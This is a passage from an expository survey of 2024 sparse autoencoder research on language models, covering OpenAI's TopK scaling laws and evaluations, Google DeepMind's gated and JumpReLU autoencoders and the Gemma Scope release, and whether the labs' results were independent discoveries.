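First, the team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's encoder and decoder directions started out the same, and then let training change them separately. If both directions start at random, the latent adds something unrelated to the input that activated it. Anthropic adopted the same initialization at about the same time.

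The second measure, called AuxK, gives dead latents something to learn from. At each training step the team computed the error left by the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂, and had the dead latents with the highest values, typically 512 of them, try to reconstruct that error. If their attempt is ê, the full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. The extra term pulls dead latents towards whatever the live ones are missing, until some of them are useful enough to enter the top k. It resembles an earlier Anthropic technique called "ghost grads" and adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

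In the 16-million-latent autoencoder, 7% of latents were dead, leaving about 15 million live ones. Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice the size, had 12 million live latents, but it was trained on a different model at a different layer. Live latents are not necessarily meaningful, and a low death rate mainly shows that the training compute was not wasted.

To run an autoencoder this large, the team split it 512 ways across processors and wrote its own code for the matrix operations to skip latents that are zero. This eliminates most of the work in the decoder and in computing the gradients. Most of the remaining computation is the encoder's first pass, which must still calculate every latent to rank them. In theory, skipping the zeros reduces computation by up to a factor of six. At the largest sizes, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than the team's.

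### The scaling law for latents and sparsity

Like Anthropic, OpenAI first looked for the lowest error it could reach with a given amount of compute. Gao and colleagues fitted this error with the curve 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084, where C is the compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining used. Extended far beyond the amounts of compute they tried, the curve gives an error of about 0.15 for an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining.

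"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes this way of comparing autoencoders as arguably unprincipled. Language models are useful for their predictions, but autoencoders are useful for their latents, and a bigger dictionary can reduce the error without improving the latents. One reason is that the choice of which latents to activate carries information. Picking 32 latents out of 131,072 conveys about 426 bits, compared with about 650 bits for picking 32 out of 16.8 million.

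They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving, with k held fixed. The number of tokens this took on GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Ten times as many latents would need about 4.5 times the tokens, and so about 45 times the compute. They pointed out that this trend must eventually break, because each latent would learn from less and less data. If data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, as Anthropic suggested, large autoencoders would need even more compute.

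For autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4, the normalised error followed a joint law in n and k:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term falls as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain n, so it is the error that would remain with any number of latents. For k = 32, the law simplifies to about 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20. The table gives the law's values for two dictionary sizes and two values of k.

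| Active latents (k) | Total latents (n) | Term that falls with n | Remaining term | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The figures for 16.8 million latents are extrapolated from the law, because the team's largest autoencoder did not reach convergence. At k = 32, making the dictionary 128 times larger removes a little over half of the first term, and the second term then makes up two-thirds of the remaining error. Extra latents help more when k is larger. Each doubling of n lowers the first term by about 11% at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128. The law holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

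OpenAI's researchers had not expected to need a term for error that remains however large the dictionary grows, because an unlimited dictionary could in principle reconstruct everything. But the fits were substantially worse without the term. The researchers guessed that activations contain a range of components, some with much less structure than others. On pure random noise in 768 dimensions, the error fell only as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. The error from a noise-like component would look constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes, so the term may represent a very slow decline that the fit treats as a floor.

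Later work supports the idea that part of the error is different in kind. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark, 2024) splits the error into a part that can be predicted linearly from the activations and a part that can't. The nonlinear part was harder for a new autoencoder to learn, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered directions than the linear part.

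OpenAI fitted its law at a single layer of GPT-4, so the constants above may not hold at other layers. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted a version of the law to 844 of Google DeepMind's autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The benefit of extra latents varied from layer to layer, and the geometry of the activations predicted this variation better than the layer's depth did. In experiments with artificial data, the error fell more slowly when the data varied in more independent ways. More error remained at the largest size when the data lay on a more strongly curved surface, because a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate a curve. At most layers the group had just two dictionary sizes, too few to estimate an error floor, so its evidence about the floor in real models comes from six layers in each.

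A falling error also does not show that an autoencoder is finding more concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) first considered the case where each feature is a single direction and the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). An autoencoder with N latents then does best by covering the N most common features. The remaining error is the total frequency of the other features, which is proportional to N^−α, a power law. This allocation agrees with Anthropic's finding that common concepts get latents first.

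But if some features take up several dimensions, such as positions on a circle, an autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by giving a common circle more latents, each covering a shorter arc, and never represent the rarer features. In one simulation with a single such feature, 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether this happens in real models. When they let the strength of their artificial features vary, the extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss, which would make the problem much milder.

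### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with k fixed at 32 on models of different sizes from the GPT-4 series. Autoencoders for larger models needed more latents to reach a given error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew.

This makes it harder to keep up with new models simply by training bigger dictionaries, because larger models need larger dictionaries and gain less from each increase in size. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024), says that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model may take billions or trillions of latents, which would be difficult even with the new training methods. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion by counting how many concepts its dictionaries lacked.

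### Four measures of quality

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee useful latents, so Gao and colleagues proposed four other ways to evaluate autoencoders. They ran most of these tests on GPT-2 small.

The first measure was downstream loss, of which the GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2%. When GPT-4 ran on the autoencoder's reconstruction, its loss equaled what a model would reach with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

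Both numbers describe the same result, but the first compares it with a model whose residual stream is all zeros. If a hypothetical model had a loss of 2.0, and setting its residual stream to zero raised the loss to 12.0, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 would recover 98.2% of the difference. Yet language models improve slowly with compute, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute can easily have a loss 0.18 higher. The compute comparison is more informative because it measures the loss against models that people might actually use. That comparison also comes from replacing the activations at only one layer.

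The second measure tested whether the autoencoder had found concepts OpenAI's researchers expected a good one to find. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an Amazon review is positive, whether a text is in Greek, whether a person is a journalist and whether an act is just. For each task they trained a simple classifier on each latent separately and kept the lowest loss, then averaged these losses over the tasks.

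Larger dictionaries generally scored better. TopK usually beat the standard design, and both scored far better than the model's own coordinates. On GPT-4, scores improved during training, although the autoencoder never saw the labels. In the 16-million-latent run, the improvement began only after about 10 billion tokens. OpenAI's researchers called the measure noisy and noted that it rests on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural. A larger dictionary also gives the search more latents to choose from, so some of its advantage may be due to chance.

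The third measure was whether a simple explanation could account for when a latent is active. The researchers worried about explanations that are too broad. In OpenAI's earlier work on explaining neurons, one unit responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" still scored well. Such an explanation has high recall, since it covers nearly all the cases where the unit is active, but low precision, since it also covers many where the unit is inactive.

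Having GPT-4 judge precision took too much compute, so the team used an improved version of a less demanding method called Neuron to Graph. Given a passage that activates a latent, the method finds the shortest final stretch that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then tests which words it can replace while keeping the activation at or above that level. This produces short patterns with gaps. The team built the patterns from up to 16 examples per latent and measured recall on another 16.

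Latents were easier to explain in this way when the dictionary was larger and k was smaller. Explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of explanations of latents from the standard design, but slightly lower precision. OpenAI took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer stray activations.

Gao and colleagues then ran GPT-2 small on the activations that the patterns predicted, in place of the real ones. In the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each word from the previous word alone. But they reported that the patterns failed to explain most of what the autoencoder reconstructed, partly because the patterns can describe only simple sequences of words.

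The fourth measure was based on the idea that a natural unit of computation should have limited effects. The team set one latent to zero at a time and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token, over a window of 16 tokens. It then squared the sum of the absolute changes and divided by the sum of their squares. If m outputs change equally and the rest don't change, the result is m, so it acts as a count of the outputs affected.

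Removing a latent affected 10–14% of the outputs by this count, compared with 60% for one of the model's own coordinates and about 64% in theory for a random vector. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" called these effects sparse in an absolute sense. The comparison with the coordinates is more persuasive than the absolute figure, because with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, 10% of the outputs over 16 positions is around 80,000 numbers.

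More total latents generally improved all four measures. Raising k made latents harder to explain with simple patterns, but it also made their effects sparser and, up to a point, improved the scores on the 61 tasks. At k = 512, close to GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, many latents were active much of the time and the trends no longer held.

### What the latents responded to

Most latents in the GPT-2 small autoencoders seemed interpretable to OpenAI's researchers, even on randomly chosen text that activated them. One responded when a token broke a repeating pattern, and it made further breaks more likely. Another responded inside nested quotation marks and raised the probability of the tokens that close them. A few were active on a large share of all tokens. The most frequent, active about 40% of the time, grew stronger towards the end of a passage.

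The GPT-4 latents tended to be more complex. Some responded to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. OpenAI highlighted one that responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

OpenAI's paper relied much less on steering than Anthropic's. OpenAI's researchers found latents for profanity and sexual content in GPT-2 small, and setting the profanity latent to negative values made the model swear significantly less, except when it was copying from the prompt. They described no such experiment on GPT-4, so the evidence that GPT-4's latents affect its output is weaker than Anthropic's evidence for Sonnet.

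### Limitations and what OpenAI released

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that a large fraction of the random activations examined, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. The researchers hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would fix this. OpenAI described the same problem in its announcement and added that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was correct. Finding latents at one point in a model also does not show how the model computes them or how later layers use them.

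All the experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, which OpenAI's team suspected was too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. The autoencoders also did worse on tokens later in a passage, perhaps because the model's activations hold more information by then, so longer passages might have produced larger reconstruction errors. The team did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence, so the results for that autoencoder probably understate what one of its size can do.

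In the online discussion, Gao and colleagues said they hoped a reliable recipe for training autoencoders would let researchers find the method's real weaknesses sooner, with less doubt about whether they had simply trained the autoencoders badly.

OpenAI published its training code with the paper and also released a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a model that outside researchers could run and modify. The autoencoders cover five points in each layer, including the MLP neurons and the residual stream, according to the notes in OpenAI's code repository. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists them in two sizes, with about 32,000 and 131,000 latents (*Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, 2024).

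For GPT-4, OpenAI published only a viewer that shows text that activates each latent. It did not release the weights of the 16-million-latent autoencoder, which would have been of little use without access to GPT-4's activations. Outsiders could check the method on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, but could not verify the GPT-4 results.

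## Google DeepMind's training methods and the Gemma Scope release, April to August 2024

Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on models whose weights anyone could download. It published two changes to the standard autoencoder, in April and July 2024, and used the second to train Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders. Senthooran Rajamanoharan was lead author of both method papers. The team also included Neel Nanda, who had repeated Anthropic's 2023 experiments.

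### Gated autoencoders

The standard encoder determines whether each latent is active and estimates how strong it is. The L1 penalty helps with the first task but makes the estimates too low, a problem called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two calculations so that the penalty would affect only whether a latent is active.

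Let uᵢ be the match between the recentred activation vector and latent i's encoder direction. The gated encoder computes

gᵢ = uᵢ + cᵢ

mᵢ = sᵢuᵢ + eᵢ

zᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The gate, gᵢ, determines whether the latent is active, and the magnitude, mᵢ, determines how strong it is. Both use the same direction, so each latent needs only two more numbers than in the standard design, a scale sᵢ and a second offset.

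The worked example from the first section shows the difference when every gate has an offset of −0.5 and the magnitudes are the plain matches (sᵢ = 1 and eᵢ = 0).

| Latent | Match | Gate | Standard activation | Gated activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.72 | −1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.28 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The standard encoder's offset removes the interference on latent 4 but weakens latents 1 and 2. The gated encoder subtracts 0.5 only when determining which latents are active, so latents 1 and 2 keep their full strength and the reconstruction is exact.

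The gate is harder to train than an ordinary latent. It is either open or closed, so a tiny change in its offset usually has no effect on the output, and there is no gradient to follow. The team's loss function works around this:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(g₁) + … + ReLU(gₙ)) + ‖x − x̂′‖²

The second term is an L1 penalty on the gate values. By itself it would close every gate, so the third term penalizes errors in a second reconstruction, x̂′, which uses the positive gate values as the latents' strengths. This reconstruction is accurate only if the gates are open for the latents needed to reconstruct the input. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the gate values, which the L1 penalty shrinks, can't distort the dictionary. Performance fell when the team let the third term change the decoder.

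Running the decoder twice makes each training step take about 50% more compute, so the team gave the standard autoencoders 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. It tested both designs on a one-layer model, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma 7B, an earlier open model from Google.

At many points in these models, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as standard ones to recover the same share of the loss. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 7B, for example, a standard autoencoder recovered 97.15% with an L0 of 27.8, and a gated one recovered 97.14% with an L0 of 12.3. These percentages overstate how well both autoencoders performed, for the reason Gao and colleagues gave. With either one, the model's loss rose substantially, from 2.54 to 3.03.

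Some of the other comparisons are less reliable because training had partly failed. In the residual stream at layer 6 of Gemma 7B, no standard autoencoder kept more than 39% of its latents alive, while most of the gated ones kept over 90%. The team found few patterns distinguishing the runs that ended with many dead latents.

Gated autoencoders almost eliminated shrinkage. In the layer 20 example, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions were about 12% too small overall, while the gated one's were within 1% of the right size. But the reduced shrinkage explained only a small part of the improvement over standard autoencoders. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard autoencoder's directions and refitted only the strengths of its latents, most of the gap between it and the gated autoencoder remained. OpenAI's refitting experiment with TopK had a similar result.

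Most of the gain therefore came from learning better directions, in the encoder, the decoder or both. To test the dictionaries alone, the team discarded the encoders and used a slower search algorithm to choose the latents for each activation vector. In this test, the best gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best standard one, so much of the advantage seems to come from the encoder.

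The evidence on interpretability was weaker. Raters judged 342 randomly chosen latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 7B without knowing which design they came from, scoring each 0, 1 or 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded that gated latents were at least comparable to standard ones in interpretability. It also acknowledged that removing the very weak activations that standard autoencoders tend to produce might easily close part of the gap in L0.

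### JumpReLU autoencoders

Because a gated latent's gate and magnitude share a direction, its gate is equivalent to a threshold on its magnitude. The latent is active when mᵢ is above eᵢ − sᵢcᵢ. In July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the separate gate and trained the threshold directly. If mᵢ is now the ordinary encoder output for latent i before any activation function, and θᵢ is that latent's threshold, then

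zᵢ = mᵢ if mᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The activation function is called JumpReLU because its output jumps from 0 to θᵢ at the threshold. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as the gate, with latents 1 and 2 at full strength and latent 4 at zero.

The penalty is now on L0. With λ = 0.1, the penalty in the example is 0.2 however strong the two active latents are. Making them weaker would only increase the error, so this loss function does not reward shrinkage.

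But L0 changes in jumps, and so does the new activation function. Moving the threshold slightly changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty for a given token, unless that token's match happens to lie right at the threshold. The solution in *Jumping Ahead* depends on the fact that training is meant to reduce the average loss over all tokens, and this average does change smoothly. Raising the threshold a little turns the latent off for the small share of tokens whose match lies between the old value and the new one. The slope of the average loss is

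(average of Iᵢ when mᵢ = θᵢ, minus λ) × pᵢ(θᵢ)

Iᵢ is the increase in squared error from turning the latent off, λ is the resulting reduction in the penalty, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of tokens at the threshold. Training raises the threshold if the increase in error is less than λ and lowers it if the increase is more than λ.

In the simplest case, a latent matches its feature exactly and does not overlap with the others in use. Turning it off at strength θ adds θ² to the error, so the threshold settles where θ² = λ. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.32, which would keep the match of 1.00 in the example and remove the interference of 0.28. In a real model, matches near the threshold are a mixture of weak features and interference. Including interference doesn't reduce the error, so its presence pushes the threshold higher.

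The slope still has to be estimated from a batch of 4,096 tokens, hardly any of which will lie exactly at the threshold. The team therefore used every token whose match fell within a narrow window around the threshold, 0.001 wide on activations scaled to an average squared length of one. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier because it contains fewer tokens, while a wider one biases the estimate by including tokens too far from the threshold. The training code replaces the missing gradient with an artificial one that is non-zero only inside the window. Such a replacement is called a straight-through estimator, and the paper's contribution was to show that this version estimates the true slope of the average loss.

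Unlike TopK, JumpReLU can use more latents for a complicated token and fewer for a simple one. Training it also takes less compute than training TopK or the gated design, because it doesn't need to rank all the latents or add an extra loss term to prevent dead ones. TopK lets researchers choose L0 in advance. *Jumping Ahead* shows that they can also choose JumpReLU's average L0 by changing the penalty to the squared relative difference between L0 and a target.

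### How JumpReLU compared with TopK

The team trained JumpReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens for each. The activations came from the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at three layers. The TopK versions used OpenAI's AuxK loss.

At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently had a lower downstream loss than the gated design and did at least as well as TopK, often slightly better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called this a "mild improvement", and the team's announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, described JumpReLU as narrowly the best method available. So small a lead probably doesn't mean much, since the team was comparing its own method with its own version of OpenAI's, on one model. Preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results.

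JumpReLU and TopK both produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than the gated design did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most about 80 of 131,072 latents, but because they were active so often, they accounted for a larger share of the activations on any given token. The team thought a different loss function might remove them, though JumpReLU might then lose its advantage over the gated design.

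In a blind study, five people rated 405 latents from 81 autoencoders and found the three designs about equally interpretable. In an automated test, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders and made predictions from them. The differences between designs were small compared with the variation within each one. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, so the test measures how well a description fits those passages but not whether it holds for new text.

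Later work kept the JumpReLU activation function but changed how to train it. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that autoencoders trained with Anthropic's method seemed to do better than BatchTopK at high L0. The test, on Gemma 2 2B, measured how well small groups of latents identify labelled concepts.

### What Gemma Scope contains

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 and published the paper in August. All the autoencoders use JumpReLU. They cover three sites in each layer: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP.

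| Subject model | Dictionaries at every layer and site | Further dictionaries, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16,384 and 65,536 latents | Up to 524,288 latents at layer 12; about 1 million at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16,384 and 131,072 latents | Up to 524,288 latents at layer 20; about 1 million at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | None | 131,072 latents at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
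| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | None | 16,384 and 131,072 latents at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

This comes to more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. For each combination of model, layer, site and size, the team released several versions with different L0, making over 2,000 autoencoders in all. These let researchers check whether a result depends on a particular L0.

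Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 34 million latents at a single point in Claude 3 Sonnet, while Google DeepMind spread a similar number over hundreds of points in smaller models. Gemma Scope's largest dictionaries have about a million latents each, the same as Anthropic's smallest one for Sonnet, so they are less suited to finding rare concepts in any one layer.

### Why every layer matters

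Anthropic and OpenAI had each studied their largest models at a single layer. In an example about Kobe Bryant, Anthropic's researchers set latents to zero and found that they affected the answer, but could not tell from this how the model had got from the player to the state where he played.

With dictionaries at every layer, researchers can trace this kind of computation through the model. They can turn off a latent in an early layer, see which later latents change, and repeat this from one layer to the next to find a circuit, a set of connected latents that together carry out a task. The dictionaries for attention and MLP outputs help show which part of a layer a change came from. Other researchers had traced circuits of latents in smaller models, and Lieberum and colleagues wanted to make this possible in larger ones. They thought tracing circuits in larger models might be necessary for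 understanding what happens when a model reasons through a problem in writing.

Each dictionary also leaves some reconstruction error, which a circuit made of latents omits. The team's evaluations replaced activations at only one location at a time, so they don't measure how errors build up across dozens of dictionaries used together.

Gemma Scope also includes transcoders for the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input using a small number of active latents, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. A transcoder can therefore replace the whole MLP, which makes it easier to trace how earlier latents affect later ones. At the same L0, these transcoders increased the model's loss more than the MLP autoencoders did, although earlier work on GPT-2 small had found the opposite. The team listed several possible reasons, including that transcoders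 might work less well on larger or more modern models and that one of the two implementations might have had an error.

### What it cost

Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train its 2020 model GPT-3. In their announcement, Lieberum and colleagues said it took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

The team trained the smallest autoencoders on 4 billion tokens each, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an autoencoder with 131,072 latents could process 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, so training it on 8 billion tokens would take about a day. But the team had to train more than 2,000 autoencoders and experiment with the settings beforehand.

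Storage was a larger obstacle. The team saved the subject models' activations to disk so that it could train many autoencoders on the same data. For one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes. The whole project needed about 20 pebibytes, or more than 22 million gigabytes. Even so, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as regenerating them once with the subject model.

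Reading the data back was also difficult, because training one autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B required more than a gibibyte per second to keep the chips busy. The team therefore built servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training runs. Few academic groups could have done this, which is the main argument for having a company do it once and release the results.

### How well the autoencoders worked

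Lieberum and colleagues evaluated the autoencoders mainly on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each. At every site, allowing more active latents lowered the downstream loss. At a given L0, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing an attention or MLP output, although the normalised reconstruction errors were roughly similar. The team reasoned that a single layer's output is only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it has a limited effect.

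A low downstream loss for an MLP dictionary is therefore not evidence that the dictionary describes the MLP well, because the model may not depend much on that layer for the text in question.

Larger dictionaries gave a lower downstream loss at the same L0. Most of their latents were active less often, which is consistent with the latents being more specific, but a small group of very frequent latents remained at every size. Lieberum and colleagues were unsure whether researchers should always use the largest dictionary. The sparsity penalty may cause a large dictionary to use one latent for a common combination of features, such as "red" and "triangle", where a smaller one would use a latent for each, and this lowers L0 without finding any new features. To help others study the question, the team released a series of dictionaries for one layer of each of the two smaller models. The size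 doubled at each step, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, and everything else was kept as similar as possible.

Most of Gemma Scope covers the base models, which have only learned to predict text. People mostly use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to answer questions and follow requests. To test whether the autoencoders also work on these models, the team generated 1,024 responses with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed its activations. Autoencoders trained on the base model increased the loss only a little, and slightly more than those trained on the instruction-tuned model.

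The difference in reconstruction error was larger. The team suggested that further training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones for conversation that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, the base dictionaries are adequate for most purposes but could miss the new features, which would matter to anyone studying behaviour that appears only in conversation.

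Results also varied with a token's position and the kind of text. In the residual stream, reconstruction error rose quickly over the first few tokens and then levelled off gradually, so OpenAI's 64-token passages may have made its autoencoders look more accurate than they would be on longer text. Gemma Scope's autoencoders did best on mathematics exercises, which are very formulaic, and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They were trained mostly on English text.

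The Gemma Scope paper has no new study of whether the latents are interpretable. It repeats the ratings from *Jumping Ahead*, which covered only one dictionary size at three layers of Gemma 2 9B.

### The release and the open problems

The team published the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the CC-BY-4.0 licence. The licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the weights, including commercially, if they give credit. Google licenses the Gemma 2 models separately, under its own terms. Some researchers had early access to the autoencoders for the 9B model from July.

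Lieberum and colleagues also provided tutorials on loading the autoencoders and on training new ones with JumpReLU. Google DeepMind released Mishax, a software library that helps researchers access a model's internal activations. For people who don't write code, Neuronpedia hosted an interactive introduction to interpretability based on Gemma 2 2B.

The Gemma Scope paper ends with 25 open problems that the team hoped others would work on. Several are about circuits, such as finding the procedure that Gemma 2 2B uses to add numbers. Others concern how autoencoders could handle features that form a circle or features that a model computes across several layers. Templeton and colleagues had also seen the handling of features computed across layers as a weakness of the method.

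Lieberum and colleagues also listed basic questions about autoencoders, including whether they find a model's "true" concepts at all and how robust the claims about interpretability are. They also asked whether, in a fair comparison with other methods, autoencoders could help with practical tasks such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Google DeepMind released a larger successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. By then, however, the team had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

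## Whether the three results were independent discoveries

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their large autoencoders between 21 May and 31 July 2024. Their agreement is stronger evidence that the method scales if the labs worked separately than if they all followed one recipe or each other.

A group discovers a result independently when it reaches it without using another group's work on the same problem. Agreement can look the same from outside when two groups start from the same published paper, when their members talk and settle on the same choices before either group publishes them, or when one group reads the other's result and extends it. A single paper can contain results of all these kinds, so it is more useful to ask about particular techniques and findings than about whole papers.

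### The study of simultaneous discovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that inventors combine existing elements, so once there were boats and steam engines, somebody would build a steamboat.

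Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He argued that many discoveries seem to have had one discoverer only because other people working on the problem stopped when they saw the answer in print. When several groups reach a result at almost the same time, the usual inference is that existing knowledge had put it within reach, and that it would have appeared soon even if any one of the groups had not existed.

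This inference is weaker because multiples can arise by chance. The psychologist Dean Simonton showed in 1979 that the numbers of double, triple and larger multiples roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, unconnected events coincide. If each possible discovery attracted an average of one successful group, 37% would never be made, 37% would be made by one group, and 26% by two or more. About two-fifths of the discoveries made would be multiples, even though more than a third of possible discoveries would be missed.

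Copying and common causes make it harder to treat the 2024 results as independent discoveries. If one group publishes a promising method and three rich companies take it up, they will probably finish around the same time. The timing is then evidence of a common starting point and similar resources, but only weak evidence that the result would have appeared without the original publication.

### The timeline

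The labs published a good deal between the small-model results of autumn 2023 and the large autoencoders of summer 2024. Anthropic posted a set of informal notes in January 2024 and more in each of the next three months. In March, OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, a tool for investigating the behaviour of small language models, along with autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind published a similar set of notes, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), on 19 April.

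| Date | Lab | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes *Towards Monosemanticity*, on a one-layer model |
| January 2024 | Anthropic | Notes on an eight-layer model and on "ghost grads", a way of reviving dead latents |
| February | Anthropic | Notes on dead latents, shrinkage and training settings |
| 4 March | Anthropic | Releases Claude 3 Sonnet |
| March | OpenAI | Releases Transformer Debugger |
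| March | Anthropic | Notes on an 18-layer model |
| 19 April | Google DeepMind | First progress update |
| Late April | Google DeepMind | Publishes gated autoencoders |
| April | Anthropic | Notes on its new training recipe and scaling laws |
| Mid-May | OpenAI | The leaders of the Superalignment team leave |
| 21 May | Anthropic | Publishes the Sonnet results |
| 6 June | OpenAI | Publishes the GPT-4 results |
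| June | Anthropic | Notes on tests of TopK and gated autoencoders |
| July | Google DeepMind | Publishes JumpReLU autoencoders |
| 31 July | Google DeepMind | Announces Gemma Scope, with the paper following in August |

The models in Anthropic's notes had eight layers in January and 18 in March. In April, Anthropic reported dictionaries with several million latents, on models of various sizes. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed the notes, so they could see that Anthropic was scaling up its sparse autoencoder work.

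### Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's paper came out 16 days after Anthropic's. The software developer Willison, commenting on OpenAI's announcement that day, called it a similar result. But OpenAI's project can't have begun as a response to Anthropic's paper. Five of OpenAI's nine authors had also worked on Transformer Debugger, so the group had working autoencoders by March at the latest. In the online discussion of their paper, Gao and colleagues said that before they launched the big run, they had compared TopK extensively with the alternatives on a small scale and worked out how to adjust all the settings for size.

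OpenAI's central technique, TopK, did not come from Anthropic either. Gabriel Goh, one of the authors, suggested it.

Much of the rest of the recipe did come from Anthropic. Gao and colleagues credit *Towards Monosemanticity* with their baseline design, their starting value for the vector b, the rule that decoder columns have length one, and the gradient correction that goes with it. They followed Anthropic's April notes in finding the lowest error for each compute budget, and used the April version of the sparsity penalty when they trained standard autoencoders on GPT-4 for comparison.

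Gao and colleagues say that they took their 10-million-token threshold for dead latents from Anthropic's Sonnet paper, but their AuxK loss typically uses the same threshold during training. Unless they trained their largest autoencoder in the 16 days between that paper and their own, they were already using this threshold before Anthropic's paper appeared. They may have taken it from the April notes, which have the same definition, or chosen it themselves and cited Anthropic when they wrote their paper.

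To find relevant latents, Gao and colleagues wrote a prompt and picked one possible next token to explain and another to compare it with. They then used gradients to estimate how much each latent affected the first token's probability relative to the second's. They credit both the Sonnet paper and OpenAI's own Transformer Debugger for this method. Anthropic had described much the same procedure in March, the month OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, and had used it to find a basketball latent behind a model's answer about Michael Jordan. The coincidence is not very surprising, because both labs were adapting a family of gradient methods that researchers had used on image classifiers for a decade.

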